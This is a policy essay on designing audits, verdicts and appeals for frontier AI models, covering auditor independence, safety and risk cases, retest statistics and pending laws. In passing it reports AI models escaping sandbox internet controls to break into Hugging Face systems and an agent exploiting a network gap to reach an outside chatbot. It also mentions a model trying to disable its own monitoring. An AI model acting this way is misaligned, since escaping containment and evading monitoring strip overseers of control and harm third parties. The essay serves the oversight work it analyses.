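Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result. They say this rule is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work from the same developer. California's SB 813 adds little to this rule. According to the text on GovBuddy, an independent verification organization may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. In Gujarat, however, the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit, and plants could get a false report without a written agreement on what it would say.

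CalMatters reports that California's other law, AB 1405, bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are helping to audit, and from taking on an audit if some other relationship would be likely to impair their independence. Neither rule stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor with no such ties.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often set the warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Few companies build the most advanced models, so Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may have to find other kinds of work.

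Research on credit ratings supports limiting dependence on one client. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Share ownership is a particular problem in AI because many of the experts own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They don't propose excluding all shareholders, since that might leave too few qualified people. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

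The shortage of experts also makes it hard to require long waiting periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. They would know where to look for problems, but someone without ties to the developer would be responsible for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that developers can't choose an auditor for accepting less access or saying less about the results. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of payment, but do not choose between them. They want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

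A fund that also assigned auditors would be closest to the Gujarat system. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it may care less about a catastrophe that would cost far more than that.

The new state laws mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In Illinois, yearly audits will begin in 2028 for developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). The auditor must be free of certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor.

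The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. If developers respond as the Gujarat plants did, an honest audit may change little with penalties this small. Publicity could matter more, because the developer must publish a redacted version of the report and give the full audit to the state.

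### How an auditor becomes powerful

An auditor gains power when a developer needs its approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy and to settle questions about insurance for AI risks, partly to increase demand for audits. But such requirements would also make a mistaken refusal more harmful to the developer. More requirements may be coming. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

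The scarcity of evaluators would add to this power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced models. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. According to Fathom, companies looking for an evaluator tend to call one of a few well-known names because they can't easily tell who else is competent.

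Licensing could help developers find competent auditors, but it might also reduce the supply. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 2029, only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits covered by California's law. If registration is slow or expensive, existing auditors will face less competition. When auditors are scarce, a six-month wait for an opening can hurt a developer even if no auditor refuses it a certificate.

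But scarcity also makes opinion shopping harder, since a developer can't threaten to leave if there is no other auditor to hire. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests this incentive isn't enough without regulation.

Writing the standard gives an auditor a different kind of power. A developer can use the logs to dispute a test result, but it has little basis for a challenge if the auditor alone decides how many solved tasks are too many. Organisations that apply for designation under SB 813 must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state can consider these when deciding on the application, and can later suspend or end the designation. These powers give the state some control over the auditor, but don't correct a mistaken verdict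 on a particular model.

### One auditor, two kinds of client

The same auditor can be too dependent on one developer and too powerful over another. Suppose it earns 40% of its income from a large developer and 1% from a small one. It has a strong reason to give the large developer the benefit of the doubt, but would hardly notice losing the small one. If the two compete, being strict with the small developer may even please the large one. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result would not prevent this, because each client could still pay a fixed fee.

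The boiler case *ASME v. Hydrolevel* shows how a competitor can use a safety standard against a smaller rival. California's working groups on AI standards must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. That should bring in useful knowledge and let rivals watch one another, but small companies may find it harder to spare the staff.

Treating every developer the same can also hurt small ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that some startups might not launch a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. Illinois's revenue threshold exempts them from the legal requirement, but a large customer could still insist on an audit.

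### Matching the remedy to the danger

The likelier error depends mainly on whether the developer can replace the auditor and how badly it needs a pass.

| Situation | Likelier error | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can choose among several auditors and values a pass | False pass | Someone else assigns and pays the auditor, and re-checks some of the work |
| The developer controls what the auditor sees | False pass | A legal right of access, or a report that counts refusals against the developer |
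| A model needs a certificate, and few auditors can issue one | False fail, or a long delay | An outside appeal, deadlines and more qualified auditors |
| The auditor writes its own standard | Either, depending on who influences it | A separate body sets the standard before testing |
| The auditor depends on one developer and also audits its rivals | False pass for the client, false fail for a rival | A limit on income from one client, and the same tests for all |

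A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. The Gujarat researchers took away the plants' power to choose their auditors, so a plant could not replace an incompetent or hostile one. Licensing more AI auditors would shorten queues and weaken any single auditor's power over developers, but it would also make it easier for developers to shop for a favorable opinion. A government that makes certificates compulsory should therefore decide at the same time who assigns the auditors, instead of waiting to see whether developers or auditors abuse the system.

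Re-checks help against both dangers because a second laboratory can repeat the tests and find that an auditor was too harsh or too lenient. They can catch a false pass, which the developer has no reason to challenge. But the second laboratory must not depend on the same developer for income or access, and it will have to recruit from the same few hundred people.

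## How could the two roles be divided?

An auditor can leave the verdict to colleagues who took no part in the tests. Alternatively, a second organisation can take over the testing, the judging or the job of arguing against the developer. The further the judge is from the tests, the less likely they are to share the tester's theory, but the harder it is for them to tell whether the tests were good. An internal panel is probably enough for a routine certificate. A decision to block a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) justifies a public panel that hears both the developer and a funded opponent.

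### A decision panel inside the auditor

Suppose an auditor with 30 staff uses the 200 hacking tasks described earlier. Six people plan and run the tests. Three colleagues who took no part in the testing and report to a different manager vote on the verdict.

The testers give the panel the plan they registered beforehand, the complete logs, a list of every test they abandoned, and a factual report without a recommendation. In the German courtroom experiments, a suspicion affected how lawyers rated later evidence, so the panel should read the results before it hears what the testers think. It then questions the testers in a recorded session, orders more tests if it needs them, votes in private and writes down its reasons.

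A separate panel within the audit firm can correct for a tester who has become attached to a theory. Little information gets lost, because the testers are still available to explain their work, and the panel might add a week to the audit. But the panel can't do much about the firm's wish to keep a client, because the same client's fee pays both the panel and the testers, and in a firm of 30 people they will probably swap roles before long.

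### A testing laboratory and a certifier

If a separate laboratory does the testing, the certifier sends it an order that specifies the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. The laboratory sends back measurements but gives no opinion on whether the model is dangerous. For example, it might report that the model solved 31 tasks when allowed one attempt at each, and 55 when allowed 20. The certifier compares the results with the standard and grants or refuses the certificate.

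A laboratory paid to run specified tests has little reason to look at anything else. If a tester notices the model trying to disable its own monitoring, nobody is paying for the extra days it would take to investigate. The contract could reserve a fifth of the laboratory's hours for unplanned tests and require it to report anything alarming. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which people examine one part of a system and treat the result as if it covered the whole. A certifier that reads only model test results could overlook weak security at the developer, or staff who use the model without its safeguards.

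A developer that hires both the laboratory and the certifier can look for lenient ones. If the certifier assigns the laboratory instead, the developer has less influence over the tests, but it may still be paying the certifier.

### Private tests and a public decision

A government agency can replace the private certifier. Private laboratories then run tests that the agency specifies, and its officials decide whether the developer may release the model. The officials don't need to please a client, though they can face political pressure.

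Stein and colleagues studied which auditing jobs governments keep for themselves. Eight of their nine cases are American: airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

Public bodies did more of the work when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to check or the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies, which need fewer audits. Private firms do most of the work for company accounts and radio devices, which are too numerous for officials to examine one by one.

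Stein and colleagues rated each industry on up to seven such factors and averaged the ratings on a scale from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scored about 2.7, aviation 2.4 and medical software 2.3, while company accounts and radio devices both scored 1.4. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. The low end is just below the score for defence contractors' cybersecurity, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. The ratings rely on rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern.

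They assumed that an auditing system is more effective if the auditor's strengths match the industry's risks, but they did not measure how well any of these systems works. The heavy public role in aviation is therefore not evidence that public judgment makes aircraft safer. Even in aviation, Boeing's own employees checked much of the 737 MAX.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that cover critical risks, need access to a model's internal workings or involve sensitive information. Private auditors could handle governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks under public supervision. A developer should choose its own auditor only if the risk is already well understood and the test is standardised.

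For the tests most likely to justify blocking a model, this means officials would help gather the evidence as well as judge it. Stein and colleagues suggest that such a team could include senior people from the developer. They would know the model best, but the agency would then need other officials to make the decision. Otherwise, the same team would both test and judge the model, with the developer's staff on it.

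An agency that only judges test results still needs staff who could run the tests. More than 70% of the auditing staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, are technical specialists. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 public employees work on aviation audits and 1,200 on medical devices, compared with fewer than 30 on radio devices. They think a country the size of the United States would need hundreds for advanced AI. In several industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines and later left more of the auditing to private firms. This suggests that governments should do more of the testing themselves while AI methods are still unsettled, and leave more of it to private firms later.

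### A safety case and a risk case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting AI systems "on trial". The developer argues in a safety case that the chance of a catastrophe during the release period is below a set limit, such as 0.1%. A team of outside experts argues in a risk case that the system could fail. A regulator or an industry committee reads both and decides.

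The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it, that it reliably behaves well, or that a trustworthy AI adviser rates it as safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these four kinds of argument in that order as models become more capable.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to break into a well-defended network. Its argument depends on five claims:

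1. The test tasks are a good guide to real attacks.
2. The model fails them even after extra training on how to do them.
3. That training would have brought out the skill if the model had it.
4. The model will not acquire the skill after release.
5. The people who designed the tasks were about as inventive as real attackers.

The opposing team needs to refute only one of these five claims. For example, it might build better software tools around the model and show that the model can then solve most of the tasks. Even if the team refutes none of them, the panel may find the argument weaker than it looks. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If any claim is false, the panel can no longer rely on the argument, although the model may still be safe.

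Clymer and colleagues want several rounds of replies and an in-person discussion, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees. They also suggest that regulators pay for opposing teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. An opposing team would fill the role that was missing in the student experiment, where having a partisan on only one side shifted the evidence. But the team may hope that an alarming report will bring it more work, so the regulator should pay it the same whether or not the model passes.

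An opponent is useful because safety cases often leave out important dangers, and evaluators may not notice. Clymer and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of the people who worked on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The company acting as independent adviser had supported the case without reading the reports behind it. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, to make people concentrate on what could go wrong.

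*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the UK Ministry of Defence and others reviewed and rejected risk cases. It adds that Clymer and colleagues use risk cases alongside safety cases, although risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The rejection therefore isn't direct evidence against using both. But risk cases lack the long record in dangerous industries that safety cases have. British nuclear regulation, for example, has used safety cases since 1965.

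Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases usually begin too late. Aerospace engineers base the case for an aircraft's safety on decisions they made throughout its design, and only partly on tests. AI developers tend to argue that they looked for problems in a finished model and found none. An opposing team that arrived just before release would also be too late, since it could challenge the tests but not the training decisions that made the model risky. The team should have access to the developer's records from early in training.

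Developers and governments have taken up the safety case more readily than the risk case. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* urged governments to encourage safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies, and that AISI researchers have written templates for them.

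In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers in aviation or nuclear power don't face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explained how the company contains and monitors its models from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

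OpenAI still judges the safety of its own models. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to an outside challenge, but METR had no duty to argue for refusal, and no independent panel heard both sides.

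### Two investigations of the same model

Two teams can also investigate the same question separately. A regulator gives both the same access and deadline but lets them choose their own methods. The teams don't speak to each other until both have submitted their reports. A third body compares the reports, asks about any differences and gives the verdict.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and that METR and Redwood Research also reported on the incident. Outsiders can question a company's account of its own failure in ways its staff may not. But if the company and the outsiders rely on the same company logs, a gap in those logs can mislead them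 both.

The benefit of a second team depends on how much its errors differ from the first team's. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each team's misses have a shared cause, such as the same weak benchmark, both will miss it about 11% of the time.

A second team also creates more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags 10% of safe models, their errors are independent, and a warning from either is enough to block release, the regulator would block 19% of safe models. If both teams must agree to block a release, the regulator will let through more dangerous models. Somebody therefore has to judge why the teams disagree, and that person needs access to both teams' logs.

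Several evaluators at one company don't automatically provide independent checks on one another's results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. An independent check would require at least two of them to test the same claim without comparing notes.

### The case for one auditor in charge

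In all five arrangements, somebody judges tests they did not run. Suppose a fault in the testing software caused 12 of the model's failures in the hacking test. A tester who saw the error messages might realise that the model could have solved 43 tasks instead of 31. If the limit were 40, a judge who saw only the score of 31 would pass the model.

Testers learn some things from practice that they can't easily write down. For example, a tester may sense that the model has recognised the test, or that another day's work on the prompts would succeed. Testers could convey more of this knowledge by talking to the judge than by writing a report, but they would also pass on their suspicions. Recording the judge's questions and the tester's answers is a reasonable compromise, because others can later check what the judge heard.

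Delay is a greater problem for AI than for products that rarely change. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly. If handing the evidence to a separate judge takes three weeks and the developer makes six such changes a year, it will wait 18 weeks a year. The judge could shorten the wait by reconsidering only the claims that a change affects.

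There may also be too few auditors to investigate a model twice. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests will need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. An audit of four threats could then need 48 people, and two independent investigations could need 96. If 300 people worldwide do this work full-time, which fits the estimate of "a few hundred", investigating one model twice would occupy almost a third of them. Opposing teams would draw on the same few hundred people.

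Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for a mistake. The laboratory can say it measured what the certifier ordered, and the certifier can say it relied on the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues call this "accountability dilution". They accept that audits will often need several organisations, because few have experts in biology, computer security and company governance, but they want one lead auditor to answer for the scope, tests, conclusions and report. They cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results. A lead auditor could still lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, but a signature makes that riskier for the person who signs.

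Brundage and colleagues propose that an outside non-profit organisation supervise the auditors. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats. The organisation could inspect an audit through re-performance, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats it. This would require the first auditor to record its methods, evidence, criteria and reasoning.

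Re-performance demands more than the re-checks in Gujarat, which repeated individual readings, because the second auditor must also reach a conclusion. It can expose careless testing, invented results and judgments that other experts would not share. It is less useful if the original plan was poor, since a second auditor who follows the same plan may miss the same danger. Two independent investigations are more likely to find what a poor plan misses, because each team chooses its own methods.

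Under the proposal, the lead auditor could still become attached to a theory, and supervision may come only after the verdict has taken effect. But a lead auditor can be responsible for the audit without having the only vote. The firm could require agreement from a panel that took no part in the tests, and name both the lead auditor and the panel members in the report.

### Which arrangement suits which decision?

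The times and staffing below are rough estimates. They assume that the judge has no backlog.

| Arrangement | Bias it reduces | Information lost | Added time | Staff | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel inside the auditor | Tester's attachment to a theory | Little | Days | A few more people | The auditor still needs its client |
| Laboratory and certifier | Tester's influence on the verdict | Findings outside the test order, and some tacit knowledge | Weeks | A team at each organisation | Either may need the developer's fees |
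| Private tests, public decision | Tester's influence, and the judge's need for clients | Much of the testers' tacit knowledge | Weeks or months | Technical officials as well as testers | Officials rely on private evidence and may face political pressure |
| Safety case and risk case | Evidence that favours one side | Whatever neither side finds or reports | Months if the opponent starts late | A full opposing team and a panel | The opponent needs access and outside funding |
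| Two investigations | Errors that only one team makes | Some, when a third body compares the reports | Weeks, if the teams work at the same time | About twice as many testers | Both may rely on the developer's logs |

For a low-stakes certificate, such as one saying that a shop's chatbot protects customer data, a panel inside the auditor is the best choice. A wrong verdict would do limited harm, and a second organisation might cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The oversight body could have another auditor repeat a random sample of the audits. If thousands of similar products need certificates, separate laboratories become more attractive, because less information is lost when routine tests are ordered in a standard form.

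Officials should hear both the developer's safety case and a publicly funded risk case before deciding whether to block a frontier model. A wrong decision could expose many people to danger or cost the developer billions, so the extra staff this requires are worth paying for. A complete second investigation usually isn't worth the expense. If the verdict depends on one disputed result, the officials can have another team investigate only that question.

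The panel should hear the case before the developer's own staff begin to use the model widely. According to 日本時事新聞, a model that OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Opposing teams would therefore have to start work during training, which Feakins and colleagues' criticism of late safety cases also implies.

Some decisions can't wait for a panel. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. An investigator who finds a danger like this should be able to order a short pause on their own, and the panel should then decide whether to extend it. Given the bail research, whoever ordered the pause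 should not sit on the panel.

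## What appeals would an AI verdict need?

Different mistakes in an AI audit need different kinds of appeal. Re-scoring the test logs can settle a dispute about faulty software in a day or two, but a dispute about what the results mean needs a fresh decision by someone outside the auditor. Appeals can also increase the danger to the public. If only developers can appeal, the appeal body will mistakenly clear some unsafe models, and nobody will contest the unsafe models that passed the first time. A regulator should therefore be able to appeal against a pass, and members of the public should be able to ask the regulator to do so.

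### What existing rules and proposals offer

Brundage and colleagues would let a developer respond at fixed points before an audit becomes final. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft, supply evidence the auditor missed and answer the provisional conclusions. The auditor would keep these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see each objection and what the auditor did about it. Any remaining dispute would go to arbitration or a similar procedure, which should not significantly delay the audit.

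The proposal leaves open whether an arbitrator could replace the auditor's conclusion or only ask the auditor to reconsider. It addresses fairness to the developer but gives customers, regulators and people the model might harm no matching right to respond.

The EU's AI Act already requires an appeal procedure for decisions by notified bodies, the private certifiers of some high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, the procedure must cover their decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued", and a body that suspends, withdraws or restricts a certificate must give reasons. The article does not specify who must ensure that the procedure exists, who may appeal, who hears the appeal or how quickly. An older EU product law, reproduced in *Chapter IV Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, required member states to ensure that an appeal procedure existed.

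The words about certificates already issued might let a customer or a competitor challenge a pass, or they might cover only appeals by a developer that dislikes the conditions on its certificate.

A bill in the US Congress is far more detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). This version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The developer could see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it.

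The July bill offers developers much less recourse in ordinary audits. An independent verification organization would assess each of the largest developers at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out the recommended changes, but would have no right to appeal against the findings.

Developers may soon have more audit findings to dispute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

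### Correcting a faulty score

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 dangerous tasks, and a model fails the standard if it solves 50 or more. The scoring software counts 54 tasks as solved, so the auditor refuses the model a certificate. But six of those 54 were failed attempts, so the correct score is 48.

Errors are easiest to catch before the verdict, when the developer checks the draft report. This check works well for mistakes that nobody would defend once they noticed them, such as a wrong model version or a misread log. It does little to settle a real disagreement with the auditor.

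The developer can spot the six mistakes only by reading the model's answers, which would reveal the tasks. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. For an appeal, the auditor could show the disputed answers to two or three of the developer's staff in a secure room and then retire those tasks.

The July bill has no draft stage. An auditor must send its report to the developer and the regulator at the same time, which stops the developer from privately talking the auditor out of a finding. But the regulator could then act on an error the developer would have noticed immediately. Sending the regulator the draft along with the developer's comments would avoid both problems.

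If the auditor rejects the correction, or the developer discovers the fault after the verdict, somebody else should re-score the logs. This should be a full review, because the second scorer has the same evidence as the first and no reason to defer to the first score. The second scorer should not know who is appealing or which score would change the verdict.

The scorer should also review all 100 answers, because a developer will dispute only the successes. If the software missed two real successes among the 46 recorded failures, the score goes back up to 50 and the model fails after all.

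If an auditor finds a fault in the scoring software, it should also re-score any other companies' models that the software scored, whether they passed or failed and whether or not anyone appealed.

### How secure is a score of 48?

On a literal reading of the standard, the model now passes. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the dangerous things that someone might ask it to do. If they are a random sample, the standard error of the score is:

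√(0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or about five points.

The model's true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 58%. Even if it were exactly 48%, a new set of 100 tasks would produce a fail about 38% of the time. The original score of 54 would also have been uncertain, even if every task had been scored correctly.

The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 50%, the developer needs a score of 41 or less. If the auditor must show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 50%, the auditor needs a score of 59 or more. At any score from 42 to 58, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

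The standard should specify in advance whether the limit applies to the score on one test or to the model's true rate, and who loses if the evidence is unclear, so that an appeal body does not have to invent these rules after seeing the score. For a dangerous capability, there is a good case for making the developer prove safety before release. A regulator that wants to withdraw a model already in use could reasonably have to prove the danger, as the Secretary would under the July bill.

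### The danger of repeated tests

A new test can correct errors that re-scoring cannot, such as badly chosen tasks, a broken tool or bad luck. A model with a true rate of 46% would fail the 100-task test about 24% of the time, so refusing every request for a second test would be unfair to some developers.

But luck also helps models that ought to fail. If the true rate is 54%, one fresh test will pass the model about 18% of the time. If the developer can take three tests and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. With five tests it is about 64%, so the procedure would pass an unsafe model more often than not, even if every test were honest and well run.

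Counting every result removes most of this advantage. If the auditor adds the three tests together and fails the model for solving 150 or more of the 300 tasks, the chance of a wrong pass drops to about 7%. A single retest with 400 new tasks would reduce it to about 5%. Larger tests cost more, but they give a developer whose model failed through bad luck a better chance to prove its case, and they make a wrong pass less likely.

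A sensible rule would allow one retest, with more tasks than the first test and a plan that both sides agree on beforehand. A different laboratory should run the retest on the same version of the model. A developer that has changed the model should submit a new application, because a good result for the new version does not show that the first verdict was wrong.

A repeat appeal should require new facts. The July bill has a similar rule for a developer that asks the Secretary to lift an emergency order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, but can quickly reject a later request unless it relies substantially on facts that are new or were not reasonably available before.

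### An internal panel or an outside tribunal

Suppose the developer accepts the score but says that 20 of the tasks are harmless textbook exercises. Re-scoring cannot resolve this objection, so somebody has to judge whether the tasks measure the danger the standard is meant to prevent.

An appeal panel inside the auditor can do this quickly, and it already has permission to see the confidential material. It should use full review, because it has the same expertise and access as the people who made the first decision and would add little by asking only whether that decision was reasonable. This internal panel would satisfy the ISO rules for product certifiers and could correct a colleague's poor judgment, but it would share the auditor's interest in protecting its reputation and keeping its clients.

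An outside tribunal is better suited to disputes about the auditor's methods or independence. To avoid depending on the auditor's records, it needs at least one member with the skills to run the tests, and the power to question the testers and order a new test.

Full review can also do harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If competent auditors agree only 80% of the time, many reversals will replace the first opinion with one that is no better. A tribunal therefore has a reason to overrule a judgment call only if it has better evidence, more expertise or greater independence.

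How much the tribunal should defer depends on how the first decision was made. If a combined auditor ran its own tests and heard no opposing case, the tribunal should fully review its findings of fact and its judgment. If an independent panel has already heard the developer's safety case and a funded risk case, the tribunal can accept the panel's judgment in close cases and concentrate on serious errors. Either way, it should apply the limit of 50 tasks as written. A developer that thinks the limit is wrong should ask the body that set the standard to change it for every developer.

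If an outside appeal goes to a private arbitrator chosen by the developer and the auditor, nobody at the hearing may want to argue that the model is more dangerous than the auditor thought. The regulator should at least receive notice of the hearing and have the right to take part.

### Complaints to the accreditor

A complaint to the organisation that licenses or accredits an auditor can deal with a pattern of bad work. By 2028, California must have procedures for suspending or ending the designation of an independent verification organization. According to the text on GovBuddy, the state must consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence. Neither a complaint nor action against the auditor restores a developer's certificate or revokes one issued to an unsafe model.

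In the EU, the Commission can ask a member state to suspend or withdraw its approval of a notified body that no longer meets the requirements. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can act itself, according to the text of the AI Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

An accreditor should defer to the auditor on close judgments but check for itself whether the auditor followed its own plan and kept proper records. It doesn't need to re-decide every case, and can learn more by comparing many, since five verdicts overturned for the same reason are more informative than one spectacular mistake.

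The threat of losing a licence would also give auditors a reason to be too strict, so developers would have more need of an appeal. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the regulator would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to make. The bill does not list failing a safe model as a ground for revocation.

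### What a court can add

A court is best at correcting legal errors, such as a refusal under the wrong standard, and unfair procedure, such as a tribunal member owning shares in a competitor. Deferential review by a court is usually enough if an independent tribunal has already examined the facts in full. If the court is the first independent body to hear the case, it needs to review the decision more closely, and human rights law may require full review of a severe penalty.

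The July bill does not meet that test. The Secretary would issue the emergency order, could choose the hearing officer, and would make the final determination. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. No one outside the Commerce Department would decide the facts afresh. Under this standard, a court would probably reject an order that relied on a scorer the department knew to be faulty, but uphold a disputed judgment about whether the tasks were dangerous.

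The bill would still give developers more protection than they had in June 2026, when the department used export controls against Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid the hearing by using another law for the same purpose.

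Lawsuits against auditors are a separate issue. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers. An auditor might turn down the riskiest models for fear that the developer would sue if an honest but critical audit lowered its share price. They suggest a narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, written so that people harmed by a model can still hold somebody liable.

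The July bill would give licensed auditors a much broader immunity from claims over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A developer's lost sales after a false fail are not losses from a catastrophe, so the immunity does not seem to cover them. If that reading is right, auditors would face greater legal risk from developers than from the public. A law could reduce the pressure on auditors by requiring developers to use the appeal procedure before suing.

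### Who may appeal?

Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe, and misjudges 10% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones. It refuses nine of the 90 safe models and passes one of the 10 unsafe ones. In total it refuses 18 models, half of them correctly.

Only the developers can appeal, and all 18 do. The appeal body corrects all nine false fails but wrongly reverses a fifth of the nine correct ones, or 1.8 models on average.

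| | Safe, passed | Safe, refused | Unsafe, passed | Unsafe, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| After developers' appeals | 90 | 0 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The appeals remove nine wrongful refusals and add 1.8 dangerous approvals. The total number of mistakes falls from 10 to 2.8, but the number of unsafe models on the market nearly triples. The appeals therefore do more good than harm only if a dangerous approval is less than five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which may be true of a shop's chatbot but is unlikely to be true of a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

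The best response is to make the appeals more accurate, since abolishing them would bring back the nine false fails. One way is to fund an opponent to defend the refusal. If this reduced the share of wrong reversals from 20% to 5%, and the appeal body still corrected every false fail, the number of unsafe approvals would be about 1.45.

If only the developer could challenge a verdict, an initial false pass would stand even with a perfect appeal body. A regulator is the most suitable challenger because it can demand confidential evidence and does not sell audits. Under the July bill, the regulator could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an auditor's findings. It should also be able to appeal when a tribunal reverses a refusal.

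The regulator would have to choose carefully which passes to review. Reviewing all 82 would expose 81 safe models to another chance of error. If the review wrongly reversed 5% of those, it would refuse about four safe models to catch one unsafe one. If the regulator could narrow the list to ten suspicious passes that included the unsafe model, it would wrongly refuse about 0.45 safe models on average.

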